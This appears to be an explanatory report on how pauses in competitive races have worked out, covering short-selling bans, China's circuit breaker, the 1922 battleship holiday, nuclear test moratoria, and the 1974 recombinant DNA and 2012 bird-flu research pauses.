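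In most of Beber and Pagano's estimates, the bans on short sales widened spreads. Across all countries with spread data, a full ban was associated with an increase of 1.98 percentage points, compared with an average spread of 4.05%. This may partly reflect the crisis, which hit the banned shares hardest. The increase fell to 0.46 points when they adjusted for conditions on each day and used only the 12 countries where the ban was limited to financial shares. It was roughly twice that when they paired each banned share with a similar exempt one and compared them for 50 days before and after the ban. The size of the harm is uncertain, but they found no sign that the bans made trading easier.

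The bans didn't support prices either. Banned shares did no better than exempt ones except in the United States, where the government announced a bank rescue at about the same time. Christopher Cox, who chaired the American regulator, said in December 2008 that the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. Regulators, mostly in continental Europe, nevertheless introduced new bans in early 2020.

A short-selling ban doesn't improve a bank's finances, and people who already own its shares can still rush to sell them. Some investors also find other ways to bet on a fall, such as options. Beber and Pagano found that bans did less damage to trading in shares with listed options. Bad news also took longer to affect the prices of shares covered by a ban, so a cautious buyer had more reason to doubt that the price reflected all the bad news. By contrast, rules that made short sellers disclose their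 positions were associated with narrower bid-ask spreads.

### China's circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops everyone in a market from trading after a large fall. American exchanges adopted one after the crash of October 1987, to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. China introduced its own in January 2016, after a turbulent year. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

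The rule's first trading day was 4 January. The index fell 5%, trading stopped, and the fall reached 7% within seven minutes of the restart. On 7 January the index hit both limits again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a model in which the expectation of a halt makes investors sell faster. The model has an optimistic investor and a pessimistic one, and the share price is normally the average of their valuations, weighted by their wealth. To use invented numbers, if the optimist values a share at 100 and has 90% of the wealth, and the pessimist values it at 80, the price is 98.

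When the market is about to close, the optimist can no longer risk holding shares bought with borrowed money, because he couldn't sell them if bad news arrived during the halt. He has to sell some to the pessimist, who will pay only what he thinks they are worth, so the price falls to 80. The optimist expects this and starts selling before the limit is reached, which brings the limit closer. Traders call this the *magnet effect*. It is strongest when pessimists have little wealth, because the price then starts higher and falls further. If the pessimist in the example had half of the total wealth, the price would fall to 80 from 90 instead of from 98.

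The effect also makes it hard to choose a limit. A regulator that relies on trading data from before a circuit breaker was introduced will underestimate how often the market would hit the limit with one, and may set it too close. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports Chen's view that China should have used a wider band than the United States because its market is more volatile. The American limits are now 7%, 13% and 20%.

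Chen and his co-authors later tested the model on trades from 2013 to 2020 in American share-index futures, which are contracts that track the market. As the market fell towards the limit, prices became more volatile, trading increased and further sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, though frightened investors might behave similarly during a large fall with no circuit breaker. The first American halt, on 27 October 1997, also gives the model some support. Trading stopped for 30 minutes. Prices reached the next limit 24 minutes after it resumed, and the market closed early. The market stabilised the following day.

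Trading halts don't always do harm. In the final version of the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. A study for the Keynes Fund at Cambridge found that when the London Stock Exchange halted trading in one volatile share, other shares became less volatile and cheaper to trade.

In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) treat a market crash as a run, in which some investors sell early in case others have to sell later. In their model, a tight limit is best when a later wave of forced selling is fairly likely, because it prevents much of this early selling. When such a wave is possible but unlikely, a tight limit encourages investors to sell early by capping what they can lose from it. Bongaerts and his colleagues think this is consistent with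 what happened in China.

Depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model bank also expect a halt, but that expectation gives them a reason to stay. Early withdrawals force the bank to call in good loans at a loss, so stopping withdrawals preserves money for the people who wait. Selling a share doesn't force the company to give up any assets, so a trading halt preserves nothing comparable for shareholders, and it prevents them from selling if the news gets worse.

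### Races in which each side gains by racing anyway

A guarantee can end a bank run because depositors who don't need their money yet gain nothing by withdrawing it from a safe bank. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by racing even if it had nothing to fear from its rival, so a guarantee removes the fear but not the incentive to get ahead.

In Gan's payoff table for two countries, each gets 2.5 if both pause, and a country that pauses while its rival races gets only 0.6. If an outside guarantor made up the difference of 1.9, neither country would have to race out of fear, since pausing would bring 2.5 whatever the rival did. But a country whose rival paused could still get 3.2 by racing, so the stable outcome would be for one country to race while the other collected the compensation. A guarantee to depositors in a sound bank costs little because depositors who believe it don't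 run, but this guarantor would have to pay every time. It is also hard to think of anyone who could compensate a country for its rival's decisive military advantage.

A rush before the halt is a danger in both kinds of race. Competitors who expect a moratorium have a reason to finish whatever it will forbid, and those who gain by racing anyway have at least as much reason to hurry. Roosevelt could limit this rush by announcing his closure on a Sunday, to take effect the next morning. But rivals who negotiate a moratorium know throughout the talks that one may be coming.

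## What followed when rival states stopped building or testing weapons?

States in an arms race have no regulator to order a halt and no government to cover their losses, so either they agree to stop or one stops and hopes that the others follow. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to stop building battleships, and since 1958 the nuclear powers have stopped testing several times, sometimes together and sometimes alone.

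### The battleship holiday of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had plans for bigger battleships, and in all three countries the cost was unpopular. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy. The five gave up their building programmes for capital ships, which meant battleships and battlecruisers. According to the treaty text on HistoryCentral, they could not start any more until ten years after 12 November 1921, apart from a few listed exceptions. The treaty also limited the total size of each fleet:

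| Country | Capital ships allowed, in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, navies could replace battleships that were at least 20 years old after the building holiday, but the new ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain could build two ships during the holiday because it had no battleships under construction.

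Japanese moderates feared that a race would burden the economy, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States had far more industry, so an open race would probably have left Japan with less than three-fifths of the American total. The ban was also fairly easy to check because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, although Japan later concealed the size of one.

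No signatory broke the ban on new battleships. In 1930 the five signatories met again in London and agreed not to start replacements from 1931 to 1936 either (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). This extended the halt from ten years to fifteen for the three largest navies, while France and Italy kept the right to build a few battleships that the earlier treaty had already allowed them.

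### What the navies built instead

The treaty text at the National Library of New Zealand defines a new warship as a capital ship if it displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries guns larger than 8 inches. A navy could build any number of warships within those limits, and by the late 1920s the main navies were all building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns.

This gap helped secure the agreement. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, says that France first demanded 350,000 tons of capital ships, and that concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept half that. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to limit cruisers in Geneva in 1927, but the talks failed because the British wanted many small cruisers and the Americans wanted large ones. In London in 1930, the three countries agreed to cap cruisers with 8-inch guns at 18 for the United States,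 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

Those 45 cruisers came to about 435,000 tons, less than the capital-ship tonnage the Washington treaty allowed the United States alone. So even if nobody would have built them without the treaty, the cruiser building was smaller than the capital-ship race it replaced. It is harder to say how much the holiday saved. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a presentation by a publisher of naval wargames, puts the capital ships due for scrapping at over 1.6 million tons, but many were old ships the navies would soon have retired anyway.

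The treaty also let each navy turn two capital ship hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States and Japan both did this, so they acquired large carriers sooner than they might have otherwise. The halt on battleships therefore pushed the rivals towards a weapon that turned out to be more effective and went on to decide the naval war in the Pacific.

### How the naval limits ended

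In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It wanted a fleet equal to those of Britain and the United States, and when they refused, it walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936. The treaty limits expired at the end of that year. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937. The United States and Japan each laid one down that autumn, and the Japanese ship, the *Yamato*, was almost twice the old size limit.

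In Europe, building had resumed earlier. Germany, which had not signed the Washington treaty, began building a small but powerful armoured ship in 1929. France answered with a fast battleship in 1932, and Italy started two larger ones in 1934.

Some of this rebound came from overdue replacements. The three largest navies had built almost no battleships for 15 years, so by 1937 most of the ones they had were nearly 20 years old or older. Many would have needed replacing at once even if the navies had been on friendly terms. A halt on building equipment that wears out creates this kind of backlog whether or not the rivalry eases.

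Japan's reasons for restraint had also disappeared. In 1922 the moderates could present the ratio as a good deal for a poorer country. After the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, officers who considered the ratio humiliating gained influence, and they were willing to risk the race that Katō had wanted to avoid. The holiday did not make Japan content with a smaller fleet. It probably did spare the three powers an expensive race in the 1920s, though a shortage of money might have slowed that race anyway.

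### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

President Dwight Eisenhower saw a halt to nuclear tests partly as a way to improve his country's image. In 1954 he told his advisers that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", according to the National Security Archive. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and concluded that supervising a test ban was technically possible. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed their conclusion and offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own.

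The talks opened on 31 October, and the approaching date led to a rush to test, as an expected halt encourages. Time magazine reported a last-minute series of small-weapon explosions in Nevada. The Soviet Union kept testing after the talks began, and Eisenhower (1958) complained about this on 7 November in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. Neither country then tested for almost three years.

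The states halted testing without a signed agreement, and no inspectors checked the halt. A history in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, calls it "unpoliced". In 1959 the United States and Britain extended it by two months, to 31 December, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did, according to Time. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted to resume underground tests because he thought the country could not risk falling behind.

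At the end of December, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. American laboratories, it said, would continue their weapons research. The moratorium had now formally expired, but both sides observed it for another 20 months. Either could resume testing at any time, but going first would have hurt its standing in public opinion.

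France was not part of the arrangement and exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian desert in February 1960. Soviet officials complained that an American ally was testing while they held back. The Berlin crisis strained the arrangement more seriously. East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall on 13 August 1961. On 31 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a weapon the next day.

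The standard counts of nuclear tests show how quickly the race recovered:

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The Soviet tests of 1961 included the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. In the 16 months after the moratorium, the two countries carried out 244 tests. The size of the rebound depends on how often they would have tested without the moratorium. At the average pace of 1957 and 1958, about 80 tests a year, they would have carried out roughly 225 tests during the moratorium. By the end of 1962, they had made up about 60% of these by testing faster than that pace. Measured against the 1957 pace, they made up more than all of the missed tests. Measured against the 1958 pace, they made up less than a third, but a rush to test before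 the halt inflated that year's figure.

### Preparation under cover of the pause

Critics of the moratorium argued that it gave the Soviet Union cover to prepare new tests. This is at least partly true, because no country can organise almost 60 tests in four months without preparing well in advance. The Soviet government must have started preparing while it was still observing the halt and taking part in the Geneva talks. But the moratorium covered only explosions, and Eisenhower had openly said that his laboratories would keep working on weapons.

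The two countries differed more in how ready they were to resume testing. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A state that intends to maintain a moratorium has little reason to keep ships, test sites and crews ready, so a rival that secretly prepares to resume testing can gain several months.

Defenders of the moratorium can point to the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. In the Geneva talks, the two sides had learned which nuclear tests they could detect from outside each other's territory and which would need inspectors. The treaty banned the easily detected tests, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, for which the two sides could not agree on inspections.

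The timing weakens the case for the moratorium, though. Nearly three years of restraint produced no treaty, and one came two years after the moratorium collapsed. By then, both sides had completed large series of atmospheric tests, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened their leaders. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that pressure to test on both sides ended the moratorium and also shaped the treaty. The treaty suited the weapons laboratories because they could continue testing underground. Most of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place after it. The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public most.

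The moratorium probably laid some technical groundwork for the treaty but did little to build trust. The way it ended made the next halt harder to arrange.

### The Soviet pause of 1985 to 1987

On 28 July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped too. Gorbachev extended it repeatedly, for a total of 19 months. In that time the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

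*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses archives and memoirs to explain why Reagan did not join Gorbachev's halt to testing. Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and, according to Jack Matlock, a later American ambassador to Moscow, were determined "never to be taken in again" by a moratorium without verification. They also thought the halt was a publicity stunt, because Gorbachev announced it on television the day after sending his letter. Reagan invited Soviet experts to observe an American test, and the White House publicised the invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

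The two countries were also at different points in their weapons programmes. The United States had begun a large modernisation in 1981 and needed tests for it, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* reported a similar view in NATO that the Soviet Union had already done the testing for its two new land-based missiles. American officials also suspected Gorbachev of trying to block Reagan's planned missile defence. Bidgood and Revill found some support for this in a 1986 Soviet document that discussed how test limits could constrain American work on space weapons.

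Some American objections weakened as the pause went on. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors investigate suspected cheating, and Time reported that Reagan replied by suggesting a meeting of experts on verification. But in the same month Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Verification could not overcome this objection, which applied even if the Soviets were honest.

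Gorbachev also weakened his own bargaining position. In March 1986 he promised not to test until the United States did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The United States tested in April, but in May he extended the pause. After that, American officials had good reason to think they could keep testing without ending the Soviet pause.

The pressure to resume testing came from inside the Soviet government. In August, FBIS (1986), an American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noticed that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the pause to his own public. In December, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet military claimed the country was falling behind. That month Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), a group of senior Soviet officials, proposed resuming tests after the first American test of 1987. The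 draft resolution, published by the Wilson Center (1986), gave the defence ministry a week to submit plans and required the party's Propaganda Department to support the decision in the media. The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union resumed later that month.

### What the Soviet pause achieved

After the pause, Soviet testing returned to its old pace but never surged to make up for the roughly 40 tests that the Soviet Union would otherwise have carried out. By the standard count, it tested 27 times in 1984 and 23 times in the last ten months or so of 1987, which is nearly the same annual rate. It then tested 16 times in 1988, 7 times in 1989 and once in 1990. The lack of a surge may be because the Soviet Union was running short of money and new weapons to test, rather than because of the pause.

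The pause did not lead to a joint halt, and it produced no new legal limits while it lasted. But experts from the two countries held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and full negotiations followed. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 both ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the pause contributed to this by putting test limits back on the agenda. They also cite scholars who believe Gorbachev's persistence reduced Western distrust.

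How much the pause contributed to the later agreements is uncertain. In September 1984, before Gorbachev took power, Reagan had already proposed visits to test sites, and relations were improving for other reasons. The American refusal to match the pause didn't prevent the agreements, but they addressed the American demand for verification, not the Soviet demand for a halt to testing.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that a state pausing alone should tell its rival privately first and choose a time when both are at a similar stage of modernisation. In an annex, Dmitry Stefanovich adds that even a pause that fails because the rival doesn't respond can help for a while. For example, he thinks Russia's 2019 promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles first slowed the arms race in Europe before Russia abandoned the promise. Western governments had little reason to value it, because they had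 already accused Russia of deploying such a missile.

### Why testing has mostly stopped since the 1990s

Gorbachev declared another one-year halt in October 1991, and this time others followed. France suspended its tests in 1992, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September of that year. In 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. States carried out over 2,000 tests before the treaty and fewer than a dozen since, according to Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation set up to monitor it (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

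The treaty has never entered into force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The largest nuclear powers could therefore resume testing at short notice.

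One possible reason the pauses in nuclear testing have lasted is that the nuclear states no longer need to test. They can maintain their existing weapons with computer simulations, records of old tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The United States has the most test data, so a general return to testing would help its rivals more. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

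The exceptions fit this explanation fairly well. France broke its own moratorium in 1995 to conduct a final six tests, and China kept testing until July 1996. Both then signed the treaty. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. These three had each conducted at most one test before the treaty, so they had much more to learn from an explosion than the older nuclear powers did.

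But technical need doesn't fully explain why states test or refrain from testing. In 2009 an Indian scientist who had helped to run the 1998 tests said that the hydrogen bomb had been much weaker than intended, though other Indian officials disagreed. If he was right, India had a strong technical reason to test again, but it has not. Another test would probably bring sanctions and endanger its nuclear trade with other countries. Political consequences of this kind seem to restrain even governments that never signed the treaty.

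Monitoring also helps, mainly by reassuring each government that its rivals are not secretly gaining an advantage, though it can't explain why states don't announce a test and carry it out. *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Chernenko's interview with Floyd, reports that over 90% of a planned network of 337 sites is ready. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive traces. Russia hosts 32 of the sites and still sends their data to Vienna, even though it has revoked its ratification of the treaty. Inspectors can visit a suspicious location only once the treaty is in force.

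These explanations reinforce one another. A government that gains little from a test is more easily deterred by sanctions, and one that knows its rivals have not tested has less reason to test. The moratorium has stabilised testing, but the wider nuclear competition continues. China's arsenal is growing quickly, the United States and Russia are modernising theirs, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

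### The dispute over very small tests

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves, and that some people thought Trump meant missiles. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said more clearly that the United States was ready to match low-yield explosions that it accuses China and Russia of carrying out in secret. Both countries deny this.

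Yeaw's main evidence against China was a tremor of magnitude 2.75 on 22 June 2020. He said there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site. Floyd's organisation detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but the alleged test could have been too small for its network to identify. Floyd said the network can only identify explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

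A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the vibrations that reach distant instruments. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the accusations against China.

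A false alarm could end the halt. Russia says it will resume testing only if the United States does so first, while American officials say they will match other countries' tests, though those tests may never have taken place. If the American government mistook a natural tremor for an explosion and responded with a real test, Russia could feel entitled to test as well, even though neither country had wanted to go first. Floyd has warned of a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped".

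A collapse might still be partial. Yeaw ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions, and the United States remains bound by the 1963 treaty. Both sides could in principle carry out very small tests without resuming larger ones. But small explosions would be harder to monitor, and each government would have to judge whether its rival was preparing for larger tests.

Some Americans also argue that their country needs tests whatever its rivals do. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, says nobody knows how well modern electronics would survive a nuclear explosion because the models date from when transistors were much larger (Townhall, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again*, 2026). He says he isn't confident that his own company's products would work. His argument shows how changing technology can renew the need for a halted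 activity. But the electromagnetic pulse that worries him most would come from an explosion high above the ground, which the 1963 treaty forbids. Underground tests could expose equipment to radiation but could not reproduce such a pulse across a whole region.

By the autumn of 2026 the United States had not made clear whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. American and Chinese officials had met quietly during the year to discuss the accusations. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks.

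## What happened when scientists paused risky biological research?

Scientists race to publish because the first to report a discovery gets most of the credit and sometimes a patent. If a researcher postpones a risky experiment, a rival may soon publish the same work.

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and a colleague had warned him that bacteria carrying its genes could be dangerous. By 1974, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, other scientists were asking for materials to do the same kind of work. Berg tried to arrange a joint pause because his own had not kept the experiment from going ahead elsewhere.

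### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently. Berg and colleagues asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" a third type, which would put other animal DNA into bacteria. The pause therefore did not formally cover the kind of work on which the race to clone insulin later depended.

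The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Nobody could enforce it, because Berg's committee belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government but can't punish anyone. Even so, Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, that he knew of no violations. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed".

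Someone may have secretly broken the pause, but they would have gained little, because scientists had to publish an experiment to claim credit for it. The eleven signatories also included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the main technique, so several of the field's leaders stopped together. Little money was at stake yet. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that nobody had put the methods to practical use, though it predicted that this would change.

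The pause ended after seven months, at a conference that people calling for restraint in AI still cite as a model. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. On the last morning they agreed overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Only four or five people opposed the final statement, among them Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed Berg's letter. Watson wanted to resume without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Fredrickson thinks a panel of lawyers helped produce the agreement. The evening before, they had described liability suits and government regulators, and the scientists became more determined to settle the matter themselves.

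The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules almost immediately and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies. Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978, so they governed the field for nearly four years. The pause mostly provided the time and motive to write them.

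The pause did not cover patents. In November 1974, Stanford applied to patent the gene-cloning technique that Boyer and Cohen had developed (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The university faced a filing deadline and would probably have applied then even without the pause. But some Stanford scientists worried about how it looked to claim the technique while telling everyone else to go slow.

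The scientists who called for the pause also alarmed the public with their warning, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research over the next few years, though none became law. In 1977 Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Scientists who expect a similar backlash have a reason not to raise their concerns publicly.

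### The race to clone the insulin gene

By 1976 there was a lot of money to be made from human insulin. Diabetics depended on insulin from pigs and cows, and bacteria carrying a human insulin gene could supply as much of the human version as anyone needed. Boyer co-founded Genentech that April. Its main rivals were Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a group led by Howard Goodman and William Rutter at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). By 1977 the drug company Eli Lilly had contracts with two research teams, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

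Harvard planned to build a high-containment laboratory for recombinant DNA, and its neighbours in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected. The city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. In July it voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The moratorium applied to the riskier experiments, which needed high containment. A citizens' commission recommended turning the NIH guidelines into a city ordinance. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the council did so. Research could then resume under a law that, unlike the federal guidelines, also covered private companies in the city.

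| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1976 | Cambridge imposes its moratorium |
| February 1977 | Cambridge lifts it |
| May 1977 | UCSF announces that it has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| Autumn 1977 | Gilbert's group is using a high-containment laboratory at MIT |
| July 1978 | Gilbert's bacteria make rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin |
| August 1978 | Genentech's bacteria make human insulin |
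| 31 October 1978 | Harvard's own high-containment laboratory opens |

The dates don't really support the idea that Harvard lost the race because of the moratorium. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and Harvard's laboratory opened 20 months after it ended. Gil (1978), in *A Scientific Race*, reports that Gilbert had to borrow space at MIT for a year while he waited. The political fight may have caused some of that wait, but the federal guidelines required such a laboratory and would have applied without any moratorium.

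UCSF is a useful comparison because it worked under the same federal guidelines but outside Cambridge. It cloned the rat gene first. By the autumn of 1978, Gilbert's group at Harvard had got bacteria to express the gene, while UCSF, by Gilbert's account, still had not. Harvard therefore seems to have made up any time it had lost to UCSF within about a year.

Genentech beat both of them to human insulin, and the guidelines mattered more in this race. Experiments with natural human genes required the highest level of containment, which very few laboratories had. Gilbert took his team to a British germ-warfare establishment that had it, and they worked there for a month without success, as he recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. Boyer avoided the problem by commissioning chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch.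 The guidelines were mainly meant to guard against unknown fragments that might come along with natural DNA, and a synthetic gene had none. Yi quotes one of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, saying that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

The rules do not fully explain Genentech's win. Gilbert told Gil that the synthetic method worked only for small genes such as insulin, while he was using insulin as a model for making proteins of any size. The Institute of Medicine's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) similarly emphasises that a company could concentrate on the product while university groups had other goals. Even if the Harvard team had been free to work with human genes at home, it might still have lost to a company that wanted only insulin.

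### Breaking the rules to win

Nobody is known to have broken the pause of 1974, but once researchers were racing each other, they broke the rules that replaced it. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He seems to have misunderstood the difference between approval and certification. His laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February and, according to Yi, kept working with the clones for about another month.

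Ullrich destroyed the clones on 19 March and repeated the work with certified material after 18 April. UCSF announced its success on 23 May without mentioning the breach, which the journal *Science* revealed that September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists had begun to question how UCSF had worked so fast when similar experiments at Harvard were taking much longer. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

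The breach endangered nobody. Cook-Deegan notes that the uncertified material was safer than what Ullrich used the second time. But UCSF and Eli Lilly were still arguing over the episode in a patent case 20 years later, so a rule meant to prevent accidents had also become a way to attack a commercial rival.

Cook-Deegan nevertheless considers the guidelines a remarkable success. Scientists mostly followed them, including privately funded ones whom NIH could not punish, because they feared that a scandal would bring something worse. NIH also relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. He doubts researchers would have tolerated rigid rules for long when the rewards were so large.

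A later case showed that NIH could punish researchers who depended on its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. This broke American rules even though he did it abroad. Cline resigned as chair of his department and lost several grants.

The race did not calm down. Gilbert told Gil in 1978, "I like to rush." The danger had been a laboratory accident, which containment could make less of a risk however fast people worked. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for making a race safer than for making competitors less eager to win.

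### The bird-flu pause of 2012

In late 2011 it emerged that two groups had made forms of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread between people. An American advisory board recommended that the groups publish their conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

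On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not do any work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, or experiment with the viruses that already did. Other research on bird flu could continue. The signatories came from most of the leading laboratories in a small field, and there were no known breaches.

The two leading groups lost little by stopping, because both had already finished their experiments and submitted their papers. The board changed its mind in March, after the authors revised the papers and explained them further, and both papers came out in full by the end of June. The pause therefore protected the lead the two groups already had. A pause announced a year earlier, with neither group sure of finishing first, would have been a much harder test.

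The researchers planned to pause for sixty days, but governments needed far longer to write rules, and the pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over, but only for countries that had decided how such work should be done. Scientists with American funding had to wait until February, when the US government published seven criteria that a project had to meet, including that no safer method could answer the same question.

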